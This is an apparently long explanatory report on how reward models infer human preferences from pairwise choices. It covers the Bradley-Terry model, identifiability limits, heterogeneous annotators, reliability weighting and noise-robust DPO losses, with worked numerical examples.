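Developers rarely have three answers to the same question, but a reward model can combine answers to different questions to similar effect. Let Δ be the value of citing a source. Suppose three annotators each compare two responses to a different prompt, and the responses in each pair are equally good except that one cites a source. If all three annotators pick the response with the source, the probability that a source adds value (Δ > 0) rises to 0.95, just as if one person had answered the same question three times.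 This requires the extra assumption that a source is worth the same to all three people and on all three prompts.

The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* has an example with 50 responses, each described by eight numbers, and 200 comparisons with 10 percent label noise. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, so at least 1,025 pairs were never compared. The fitted scores still correlated with the true ones. Since the true scores depended only on the eight numbers, a model that uses those numbers has to learn eight weights instead of 49 separate gaps between scores.

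Pooling choices can't separate the effects of features that always appear together. If every response with a source is also longer, the choices could reflect a preference for sources or for length. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the error in learned scores depends on connectivity, which is how well the comparisons distinguish between such explanations. In the paper's simulations, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

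Most reward models produce a single best estimate of each score. With only one choice, the best-fitting Δ is infinite, because a larger Δ always makes the recorded choice more probable. A Bayesian model avoids this by starting from a prior. If each score has a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, as in the Stanford course, the most probable Δ after one choice of A is about 0.7, and there is still a 27 percent chance that B is better.

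A posterior over reward functions represents the uncertainty about each response's reward. It is wide for kinds of response that annotators seldom compared, so developers can see where to collect more choices and which scores not to rely on. Calculating it takes a lot of computation for datasets with tens of thousands of comparisons. It also leaves out any uncertainty about whether the assumed model of choice is right.

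### Careful choosers and large gaps

Researchers often write the probability that a person picks response A over response B as σ(βΔ), where Δ is how much more she values A than B and β measures how reliably she picks the response she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect consistency. A careful annotator with β = 2 who values A 1 point more than B picks A 88 percent of the time, and so does a noisier annotator with β = 1 who values A 2 points more. We couldn't distinguish these annotators from their choices on this pair, however many we collected, because the choice probability depends only on the product βΔ.

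If β is the same for every person and every pair, a wrong guess about it multiplies every reward by the same number, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes for behaviour in general. The ranking of responses stays the same, but larger rewards push the language model further from its starting point, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for drift. Kallus (2025) avoids this in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* by limiting how far the model may drift instead of fixing the strength of the penalty, so the overall scale of the rewards makes no difference.

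Differences in β are harder to deal with. In the experiment with the bars, the experimenters set the true gap, so Xing could estimate each person's β, and the estimates ran from 0.45 to 2.70. When the bars differ by one unit, a person with the lowest β picks the right bar 61 percent of the time, and a person with the highest picks it 94 percent of the time. An analyst who gave both people the pooled value of 1.14 would infer a gap of 0.4 units from the first person's choices and 2.4 from the second's, although the true gap is one unit for both. Nobody knows the true gap between two chatbot responses, so β can't be measured this way for them.

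### What the noise has to look like

Even a complete record of how often someone picks A may not show which response she prefers. Suppose that when she chooses, A feels worth 1 more to her than B with probability 0.6 and 2 less with probability 0.4. She picks A 60 percent of the time, but the average difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, which favours B. Response A might be a joking reply that she finds slightly better on most days and hurtful on the others.

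*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) states the general result that choices reveal no preference without assumptions about the noise. However often a person picks A, short of every time, some pattern of noise that averages zero could produce the same choices even if the person prefers B.

In their 2018 working paper, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer call this well known but rarely stated, and give an example in which the problem arises naturally. A person whose attitude to risk varies from moment to moment chooses between a certain payment of 1 and a lottery with a 5 percent chance of paying 20. She takes the certain payment 60 percent of the time, but its value to her never exceeds the lottery's by more than 0.83. When she takes the lottery, its value to her can exceed the certain payment's by up to 2.31. On average, the lottery is worth 0.05 more to her, even though she chooses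 it less often.

Defining a person's preference as whatever she picks most often is workable, but it ignores how much each choice matters to her. A developer who wants a model to serve people well on average has to account for that, since always giving the joking reply would leave this annotator worse off.

Each assumption in the table adds to the ones above it, and each lets choice frequencies reveal more.

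| Assumption about the noise | What choice frequencies then reveal |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing about which option is better on average |
| Symmetric around the true difference | Which of two compared options is better |
| The same distribution for every pair | Which of two options is better when people compared each only with a third |
| A known distribution, such as the logistic | How large the gaps are, relative to the noise |

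The Bradley-Terry model makes all of these assumptions. Symmetry sounds harmless, but choices alone can't confirm it, because nobody observes the momentary values. (Response times can sometimes take its place.)

Developers don't need to know the distribution in advance, because Kallus's method learns from the data the curve that turns reward gaps into choice probabilities. It can do this because the gap between responses A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C, and with enough overlapping comparisons, only one curve satisfies this, apart from its scale. The method uses the same curve for every pair, so it doesn't help when some comparisons are harder than others.

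### Separating what people want from how they choose

So far the annotator has been trying to pick what she values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption too. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all her skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For the proof, they choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

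Take the annotator from the start of the report, who picked the correct answer about South Africa's president. Her choices have at least four explanations:

- She wants correct answers and is good at recognising them.
- She wants wrong answers and always picks the opposite of what she wants.
- She wants nothing and clicks out of habit.
- She wants only to make exactly the clicks she makes, and succeeds every time.

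All four predict the same clicks on every pair. Watching her for longer wouldn't help tell them apart, because the theorem already assumes the observer knows what she would do in every situation. The annotator who wants wrong answers also has a counterpart in the formula σ(βΔ), since the choice probabilities stay the same if β is −1 and every Δ has the opposite sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function.

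1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour. A program for the two therefore becomes a program for the behaviour with a short addition, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. "She wants nothing" and "she wants exactly these clicks" need only that description plus a few lines. They are about as simple as an explanation can be.
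3. Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few lines. What she really wants and its exact opposite are therefore about equally simple.

These steps hold for any programming language in which such small operations have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any sensible explanation is much more complicated than the empty ones. For example, it would have to account for why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But even a very simple sensible explanation would have its opposite as a rival.

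The inference needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, that observation can't supply. People use them whenever they judge one another's motives, and their judgements often agree. Three that would help with annotation are:

- People pick what they want more often than its opposite. This rules out the annotator who wants wrong answers.
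- A response's position on the screen has no value of its own. A developer can then treat an order effect as a bias instead of a taste.
- A choice is a mistake if the annotator would take it back on learning of a factual error, as with the confident answers discussed earlier.

Knowing how a person reached a decision can also help identify her preference. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and decides to call, although her opponent Bob is acting confident. She may want his money and judge from her cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his manner that he will win. These preferences are opposites, but they lead to the same action. Her reasoning would show which preference she has, if the observer can tell what each step of it means.

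Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few such assumptions, together with enough data on behaviour, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

### When the model of the chooser is wrong

An inference based on a wrong assumption can be worse than no inference. Three choices of A raised the probability that A is better from 0.5 to 0.95. But if the annotator always picks the longer response, and A is longer, her choices contain no information about Δ, and the probability should have stayed at 0.5.

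A standard penalty for forecasts is −ln of the probability given to the truth. The penalty for ignoring her choices and staying at 0.5 is 0.69 whichever response is better. The penalty for the forecast of 0.95 is 0.05 if A is better and 3.05 if B is better, an average of 1.55, so that forecast is less accurate on average.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same when they simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and optimism. They watched these people move through small artificial worlds and tried to infer their rewards. Treating the biased behaviour as merely noisy was sometimes worse than keeping the prior. In one world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a more distant one. Under the standard model, her choice implies that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one,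 or better.

A bias can make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality would, if the observer models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever set she had, so an observer learned almost nothing about her preferences. If she planned only three steps ahead, she would leave the road to overtake when she cared enough about speed. An observer who knew how far ahead she planned could then in effect narrow the four possibilities to two.

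Noise in an annotator's choices can be informative. An annotator who never erred would pick A every time, whether it was better by 1 point or by 3. One who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks A 73 percent of the time when it is better by 1 point and 95 percent of the time when it is better by 3, so repeated choices show the size of the gap.

The model of the bias doesn't have to be perfect. Chan and colleagues found that a model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often still much better than one that treated the bias as noise. However, their simulated people acted over many steps and didn't compare texts.

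Small errors in the model of how a person chooses may cause only limited error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that in the worst case, a tiny error in the model can make the inferred reward almost completely wrong. Their construction requires a person who departs from the model at exactly the actions the observer records. Under a condition that excludes such contrived cases, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. The condition is, roughly, that making chocolate more rewarding never makes a chocolate lover more likely to choose vanilla. This result is reassuring about small errors, but the Bradley-Terry model's error is not small for a person who always picks the longer response.

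*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives an exact rule for which errors in a choice model are harmless when data are unlimited. The model must predict the person's real behaviour from some reward function equivalent to the true one. A wrong β meets this condition if only the ranking matters, but a hidden bonus for longer responses does not, because the model treats the bonus as part of the reward.

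Mistakes about the person's situation can be just as serious. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. A robot wrongly assumes she could also see a cheaper packet with more peanuts, so it may infer that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, a robot that makes this kind of mistake learns the opposite of what the person wants. Similarly, an annotator who picks response A without scrolling to the end of response B has not seen everything she appears to have turned down.

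People also choose things for their expected results. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) warns that standard reward learning can mistake such means for ends. For example, if annotators pick a clarifying question because it will lead to a better answer later, a reward model may reward asking questions for its own sake and encourage needless ones.

A good fit to the data doesn't rule out any of these mistakes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model of behaviour over time with a wrong assumption can match the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

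### What training recovers when Bradley-Terry is false

Choice frequencies can contradict the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the log-odds of choosing one response over another equal the gap between their rewards, so the log-odds for A over B and for B over C must add up to the log-odds for A over C. Training still produces scores when the real log-odds don't add up this way. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with enough data, it finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. The scores therefore depend partly on which pairs the developer decided to show.

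Xing gives an example in which this reverses a ranking. Responses A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, but annotators notice some differences more easily than others, so β varies from pair to pair. The table shows the example for one set of values.

| Choice | True gap | β | How often people make it | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
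| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted scores rank B first at 1.11, followed by A at 0.98 and C at 0. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the model ranks responses by their total wins, and B often beats C. In 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times and A wins 120 times. If annotators compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A would rank first.

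A prior, a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Xing proves that if each pair can have its own β and its own built-in bias towards one response, any set of scores fits any choice frequencies. This result is similar to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but applies to ordinary pairwise choices.

Real votes depart slightly from the formula. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Any set of scores left at least 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone would leave 2.5 percent unexplained on average, and would reach 4.2 percent less than one time in a hundred. But the best scores lost only 0.0034 bits per vote, and the evidence of a departure was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The votes also come from many people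 and prompts, so differences between people could explain the misfit as well as uneven attention could.

A dataset can fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly without recording anyone's preference. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula holds whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. A developer can build such a dataset by always labelling a strong model's response as the winner and a weak model's as the loser. The score that training recovers for a response is then the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's.

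## Can one person's inconsistency be told from disagreement between people?

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B and choose A 70 percent of the time. Each annotator might be inconsistent and pick A 70 percent of the time, or 70 percent of annotators might always pick A while the other 30 percent always pick B. In the second case, a model that always gives A would disappoint the same 30 percent of people every time.

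| | Everyone picks A 70% of the time | 70% always pick A, 30% always pick B |
|---|---|---|
| A's share of all choices | 70% | 70% |
| Two different people agree | 58% | 58% |
| One person asked twice agrees with herself | 58% | 100% |

Two different people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 whether everyone picks A 70 percent of the time or 70 percent of people always pick A. If each annotator judges the pair only once, adding annotators makes the 70 percent more precise but doesn't distinguish the two cases. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) makes the general point that pooled labels estimate the average of the annotators' individual probabilities of picking A. Fixed views are the special case in which every individual probability is 0 or 1.

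Repeated answers do separate the two cases. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* proves that they identify how much of the disagreement is persistent. In terms of agreement rates,

persistent share = (agreement with oneself − agreement with others) / (1 − agreement with others)

This is 0 when everyone wavers equally and 1 when nobody wavers. In the example, it would be one half if people repeated their own answers 79 percent of the time. In Abercrombie and colleagues' four annotation tasks, people repeated their own answers 74.2 percent of the time and agreed with each other 66.7 percent of the time. That gives a little under a quarter, so most of the disagreement came from people wavering.

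If the data record which annotator made each choice, a statistical model that relates choices across different pairs can separate inconsistency from disagreement without anyone judging the same pair twice. For example, if the people who pick the short answer to one prompt also tend to pick the short answer to the next, their disagreement with everyone else is probably persistent.

### Lukewarm coffee

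Treating two people as one can produce a model that suits neither of them. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one annotator loves iced coffee and another loves hot coffee. In each round, a randomly chosen annotator gets two coffees at random temperatures and picks the one they prefer. Nobody records who made the choice. The researchers simulated these choices and trained a model on them as if they came from a single person. The model learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys.

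Lukewarm coffee does well because the iced-coffee drinker picks it over hot coffee and the hot-coffee drinker picks it over iced.

The same thing happened with text. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences and the other preferred long ones, and the model trained on their pooled choices often wrote medium-length sentences. When the choices came from one simulated annotator who liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both.

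So pooled choices hide the difference for a single pair, but over many temperatures, two people with opposite tastes leave a different pattern from one person who likes both extremes. Dumoulin and colleagues fitted a mixture of two models and separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who had made which choice. But they had to specify in advance that there were two groups, and the method failed on the sentences. It also relies on each person following the assumed choice formula. If some comparisons are harder than others, as in Xing's example in the last section, one person's choices can also depart from the formula.

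### What is best on average

Even if a developer accepts that people differ and looks for the response that is best for them on average, anonymous choices don't reveal it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, but a minority badly need the information.

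Suppose 80 percent of users value the answer without the grant (A) 1.95 points more than the answer with it (B), and the other 20 percent value B 10 points more than A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 87.5 percent of the time and the second almost never does, so A wins 70 percent of the choices. But B is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1.95 = 0.44 points. If all users valued A 0.85 points more than B, A would also win 70 percent of the choices, but A would be better on average.

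*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that if there are at least two types of people, no method can reliably learn from anonymous choices which response has the higher average reward, however many choices it has. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by also using response times. The average itself is a contestable goal, since it assumes that a point of reward means the same to everyone. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of how to combine people's rewards a social and policy question, and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

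A little information about annotators already helps. If each choice is linked to one other choice by the same person, developers can estimate V, the variance between people in the reward difference. They can then use a better approximation of A's share of the choices:

share of A ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V

Here Δ̄ is the average reward difference and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training uses only the first term. When Δ̄ is positive, σ″ is negative, so differences between people pull A's share down towards one half, and standard training underestimates the average difference. In a simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favoured a middle option, like the lukewarm coffee, while the corrected version favoured the options that were best on average. The approximation fails when people differ very sharply. In the grant example, it would put A's share at 98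 percent instead of 70.

### When every type of person labels every pair

Suppose there are several equally common types of people, all of whom follow the Bradley-Terry model, and one person of each type labels every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can then find the model that is best on average across the types by training only on the pairs where everyone agrees.

If four types value A over B by 2, 1, 1 and −2 points, the average difference is 0.5. All four pick A in 5.6 percent of cases and all four pick B in 0.8 percent, so A wins 88 percent of the unanimous cases. This share equals σ(2), where 2 is the sum of the four differences. The share always equals σ of the sum, because each person's odds of picking A are e^Δ, and the odds that everyone picks A rather than B are the product of those odds. Dividing the sum by four gives the average. However, this method discards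 the other 94 percent of cases, in which the four disagree.

Surprisingly, direct methods like DPO, which skip the reward model, can't avoid this waste. With more than three types, any such method that reaches the right answer given unlimited data has to ignore every case in which people disagree. Statisticians call reaching the right answer given unlimited data "consistency" and making good use of limited data "sample efficiency", so the theorem shows that direct methods can't have both. The theorem assumes complete information about individual labelers, although Echenique and colleagues describe the conflict as arising when that information is missing. Without that information, even unlimited data may not be enough, as the grant example shows.

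Developers can avoid the conflict by training a separate reward model for each type of person, averaging the models' scores and using the averages to relabel the data. This uses all the choices, but it takes more computation and requires knowing each person's type.

Shirali and colleagues also tested the unanimous-cases method on a language model, with three simulated types who liked long, short and medium-length text. The rankings learned by ordinary DPO matched the true average reward in 67.4 percent of test cases, compared with 71.7 percent for their method. For each pair, however, they drew new simulated choices until all three types agreed. The test therefore shows that unanimous choices are more informative, but not how much the method is hurt by discarding the rest.

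### Reward models that output a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that give each response a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 2 points higher and both standard deviations are 1, people choose A 92 percent of the time. If A's standard deviation is 3, they choose it 74 percent of the time. The model can learn which responses have a wide spread by seeing that their results are unusually hard to predict across many comparisons.

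This method needs only ordinary anonymous choices. The researchers tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 percent for the harmlessness data, but 53 percent when the researchers combined the two without labelling which criterion applied to each pair. The drop correctly indicated that the combined data was missing information.

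Using the spread of possible scores can also make a model more cautious. The researchers collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and paired each with a safe answer and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1 percent of the prompts. A version that outputs a probability for each of several possible scores ranked the harmful answer higher for 13.4 percent when answers were ranked by the bottom 1 percent of their distributions. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model.

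The method doesn't rate annotators, so it can't classify a minority as unreliable, but it also can't identify a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects a choice but isn't in the data "hidden context", including both differences between people and one person's random errors. A wide spread could come from either. Ranking by the low end of the range might even hurt a minority. The answer about the Pell Grant would have a wide spread because a few people value it very highly, and a model with only a mean and a standard deviation would treat that spread as a risk.

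### Separate parameters for each annotator

Another option is to estimate what each annotator wants. This requires knowing who made each choice and having enough choices from each person, but nobody has to answer the same question twice. *One for All* (2022) uses a model in which every person has an ideal point in a space of features, such as length and formality, and prefers whichever option is closer to it. Everyone shares the same measure of distance, which determines how much each feature counts.

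*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (2024) proves that more people can't always make up for too few answers from each. If there are d features and each person makes d comparisons or fewer, their answers generally provide no information about the shared measure of distance. With two features, even if a million people made two comparisons each, every possible measure would still fit their answers, because each person's ideal point can be moved to match it. This holds even if people report exactly how much closer one option is. The result assumes the options have no special geometric pattern, such as many of them lying on a line.

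MultiPref, the dataset with four annotations per pair, has 227 annotators, who made about 184 choices each on average. That may be enough to estimate a few parameters per person, but not enough for the thousands of features a language model uses.

With enough data, this approach is the least likely to mistake a minority for unreliable annotators, because it gives people with unusual tastes their own scores. When data is scarce, developers often start each person's estimates at the group average, so someone with a minority view who has made only a few choices will appear to have typical preferences.

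### Scoring annotators by reliability

Many methods estimate something simpler, which is how far to trust each annotator. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). It assumes that each pair has a true answer (A, B or a tie) and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate the true answer to each pair from the votes, taking into account how reliable each annotator seems.
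2. Estimate how often each annotator gives each answer when the true answer is A, B or a tie.

Once the estimates stop changing, an annotator's reliability is her average probability of giving the true answer. RGPO drops the pairs it classifies as ties, then gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree.

RGPO needs annotator identities and several votes per pair. HelpSteer2 doesn't include identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list of annotations as a stand-in. They acknowledge that this makes the estimates less precise.

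RGPO can easily mistake a consistent minority for unreliable annotators. Suppose seven annotators always prefer the shorter answer, three always prefer the longer one, and nobody reports a tie. If the estimates start from the majority view, RGPO will treat the shorter answer as correct every time, and give the seven a reliability of 1 and the three a reliability of 0. RGPO measures consensus on a scale from 0 (an even split) to 1 (unanimity). A 7–3 vote scores only 0.12 with equal weights, but it scores 1 once the three dissenters have no weight, so a firm split looks unanimous. If all ten people wavered instead, each picking the shorter answer 70 percent of the time, they would all have about the same reliability, and a 7–3 vote would still score 0.12.

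Huang and colleagues say that the "true" answer is a statistical summary and isn't meant to be objectively correct, but they still measure an annotator's reliability by how well she agrees with it. On MultiPref, most reliability scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest belonged mainly to annotators who had labelled few pairs, so a low score can also reflect a lack of data.

RGPO improved the trained models on most measures. For one model trained with DPO on MultiPref, it raised the length-corrected win rate against a reference model from 35.6 to 38.3 percent. A language model judged these comparisons, so they don't show whether RGPO helped or hurt people with minority tastes.

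Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability without needing several votes per pair, by comparing each annotator's choices with the predictions of the model in training. Let p be the model's probability for the response that the annotator picked, and let η be her estimated reliability. The probability that her label is correct is then

w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

If the model gives the longer answer a 10 percent chance of being preferred and an annotator with η = 0.9 picks it, w is 0.5. If her η is 0.3, w is about 0.05, and training puts 95 percent of the weight on the shorter answer. Training could therefore count the choices of someone who consistently prefers long answers as evidence that people prefer short ones.

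Cao and colleagues prove that their method finds each annotator's true reliability if the model's predictions perfectly match the true preferences. When they added errors to copies of a dataset, the method's estimates closely followed the true error rates. These results support using the method when annotators make random mistakes, but they don't cover a group that consistently holds a different view. The researchers also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could cause the method to treat incorrect labels as reliable.

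Reliability scores may also be inaccurate when there are only two options, as in pairwise choice. *REALM* (2026) estimates one such score per annotator. It ranked the simulated annotators correctly in its main tests, and nearly correctly in pools of five or ten annotators with graded reliability (a rank correlation of 0.82 to 1). But on a task with two possible answers, it estimated a score of only 0.28 for an annotator whose true score was 0.9.

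Developers can investigate low-scoring annotators before discounting their choices. People who click at random agree with one another about half the time and repeat their own answers about half the time. The three annotators who always prefer longer answers would agree with one another and repeat their own answers every time. The retests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend would therefore show that these three are consistent, even though RGPO gives them the lowest possible score.

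## How do training methods allow for mislabelled choices?

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model but added the assumption that a person has a 10 percent chance of answering uniformly at random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at a constant rate, however much better one clip is. A random answer is right half the time, so this is equivalent to assuming that 5 percent of choices are reversed.

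### Errors that persist on easy pairs

Someone who hits the wrong button on one pair in twenty will do so on even the easiest pairs. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this constant error rate, because the error rate it predicts falls toward zero as the reward difference grows. It predicts that people will pick the worse response 5 percent of the time when the difference is 3, 0.25 percent when it is 6, and about once in 22,000 choices when it is 10.

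Fitting the model to such a person's choices shrinks the large differences. Suppose A is far better than B, and B is far better than C. She picks the better response 95 percent of the time in each pair, which the model fits with a difference of 2.9. Differences add up, so the model then puts A 5.9 above C and predicts that she will almost never choose C over A, but she still does so 5 percent of the time.

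A single mistaken click can also have a large effect on training. Suppose the reward model scores the correct answer about South Africa's president 8 points above the outdated one, and an annotator clicks the outdated one by accident. The standard loss for that click is 8.0, and the 5 percent floor reduces it to 3.0.

The general version uses a flip rate ε, the probability that a recorded choice is the reverse of the one the annotator would otherwise have made. (This ε is a single number, unlike the random disturbance in the random utility model.) The record shows A over B in two cases: she favours A and the record is right, or she favours B and the record is reversed. So

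P(record shows A) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε(1 − σ(Δ)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)

The probability now stays between ε and 1 − ε, however large Δ becomes.

| Reward difference Δ | Contrary choices per 100, no flips | With ε = 0.05 | With ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 27 | 29 | 36 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 23 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 5 | 20 |

Random label flips don't change the odds of either choice in a tie, and they change them most when one response is clearly better. A person's choice of the response they prefer less can come from a close comparison or from a flip, and the simulated annotators in *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, make both kinds of error. Close comparisons can produce many such choices even without flips. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6 percent of 300,000 labels drawn from a Bradley-Terry model differed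 from those a noiseless chooser would have given.

### Three ways to change the loss

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) compares several ways of building a flip rate into training. The standard loss is ℓ(Δ) = −log σ(Δ), where Δ is again the recorded winner's score minus the loser's.

- Likelihood loss: −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ)]. This puts the formula above directly into the loss, as Christiano and colleagues did.
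- Smoothed loss: (1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) + εℓ(−Δ). This treats each label as partly a vote for the other response. For DPO, the method is called conservative DPO, and Eric Mitchell proposed it in 2023.
- Corrected loss: [(1 − ε)ℓ(Δ) − εℓ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε). This subtracts the average effect of the flips. Chowdhury and colleagues call the resulting method robust DPO.

Suppose that the model scores the response the annotator really favours 2 points above the other, and that ε = 0.2, so the recorded choice is reversed one time in five.

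| Loss | Label recorded correctly | Label reversed | Average over flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 |
| Likelihood | 0.317 | 1.304 | 0.514 |
| Smoothed | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 |
| Corrected | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 |

The smoothed loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = 1 − ε, which for ε = 0.2 means a score difference of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Training on a label widens the difference if it is below that value and narrows it if it is above. This is useful when each pair has only one label, because the standard loss would keep widening the difference without limit.

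On average, smoothing has the same effect as flipping more labels, so it doesn't undo the flips already in the data. The smoothed loss for a correct label, 0.527, is exactly the average standard loss when a fifth of the labels are reversed. If the true difference is 2, standard training on labels with 20 percent flips settles at 0.99, and smoothed training settles at 0.56.

On average, the corrected loss cancels the effect of flipped labels. At a flip rate of 0.2, its mean is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, the same as the standard loss on a clean label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that this holds for every Δ and every flip rate below one half.

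The corrected loss has 2.8 times the variance of the standard loss, because it changes by 3.33 when a label flips, compared with 2. It also has no lower limit, and the loss for a single label falls towards minus infinity as Δ grows. Flipped labels prevent this when there are several labels per pair, or when the model has to fit many pairs using the same few features. A large model that can memorise one label per pair could keep lowering the loss by increasing the lead of every recorded winner, including the wrong ones.

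With enough data and the correct ε, the likelihood loss has its minimum at the true difference, so it also recovers a difference of 2 in this example. It does so even though its average over flips differs from the clean loss (0.514 instead of 0.127), which is why Chowdhury and colleagues call it biased, like the smoothed loss.

### What correcting for random flips can achieve

Random flips make a preference look weaker, but they don't change which response wins more often as long as fewer than half the choices are flipped. If annotators favour A in 88 percent of choices, a flip rate of 20 percent reduces its recorded share to 73 percent. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) similarly argues that a model trained with ordinary DPO still learns the right relative weight for each feature of the responses, provided that the features follow a normal distribution and the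 flips are unrelated to them. Under those conditions, robust losses can improve only the scale of the scores and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities.

That improvement hardly matters for some uses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since a developer who generates several responses and keeps the best one never uses the size of the gaps between their scores. The size of the gaps matters more in reinforcement learning, which balances the reward against the penalty for drift.

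Flips also make the data less informative, and no loss can recover that. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a limit on the error of their method, for a simple class of models with d parameters trained on n comparisons. It is proportional to

√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε)

To keep this limit the same, a developer needs 2.8 times as many comparisons when ε is 0.2 and 25 times as many when it is 0.4.

Training methods that allow for mislabelled choices have shown modest, uneven benefits in tests on language models. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reversed 40 percent of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset and trained Mistral-7B on the result. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model 82.7 percent of the time after standard DPO, 83.2 percent after the corrected version and 58.9 percent after the smoothed version. Standard DPO did better than either when no labels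 were deliberately reversed. The correction helped more on a summarisation task, where it raised another model's win rate from 35.2 to 46.0 percent with the same share of labels reversed.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

A single flip rate treats every label with suspicion in equal measure. ROPO instead tries to find the wrong ones, using the language model that is being trained:

1. Train with a loss that gives less influence to labels that strongly contradict the model.
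2. Partway through, drop the 20 percent of pairs with the highest loss, and continue training on the rest.
3. For each dropped pair, have the model write three new responses to the same prompt. Compare each with the two original responses, counting the original as better every time, and add the comparison with the lowest loss to the training data.

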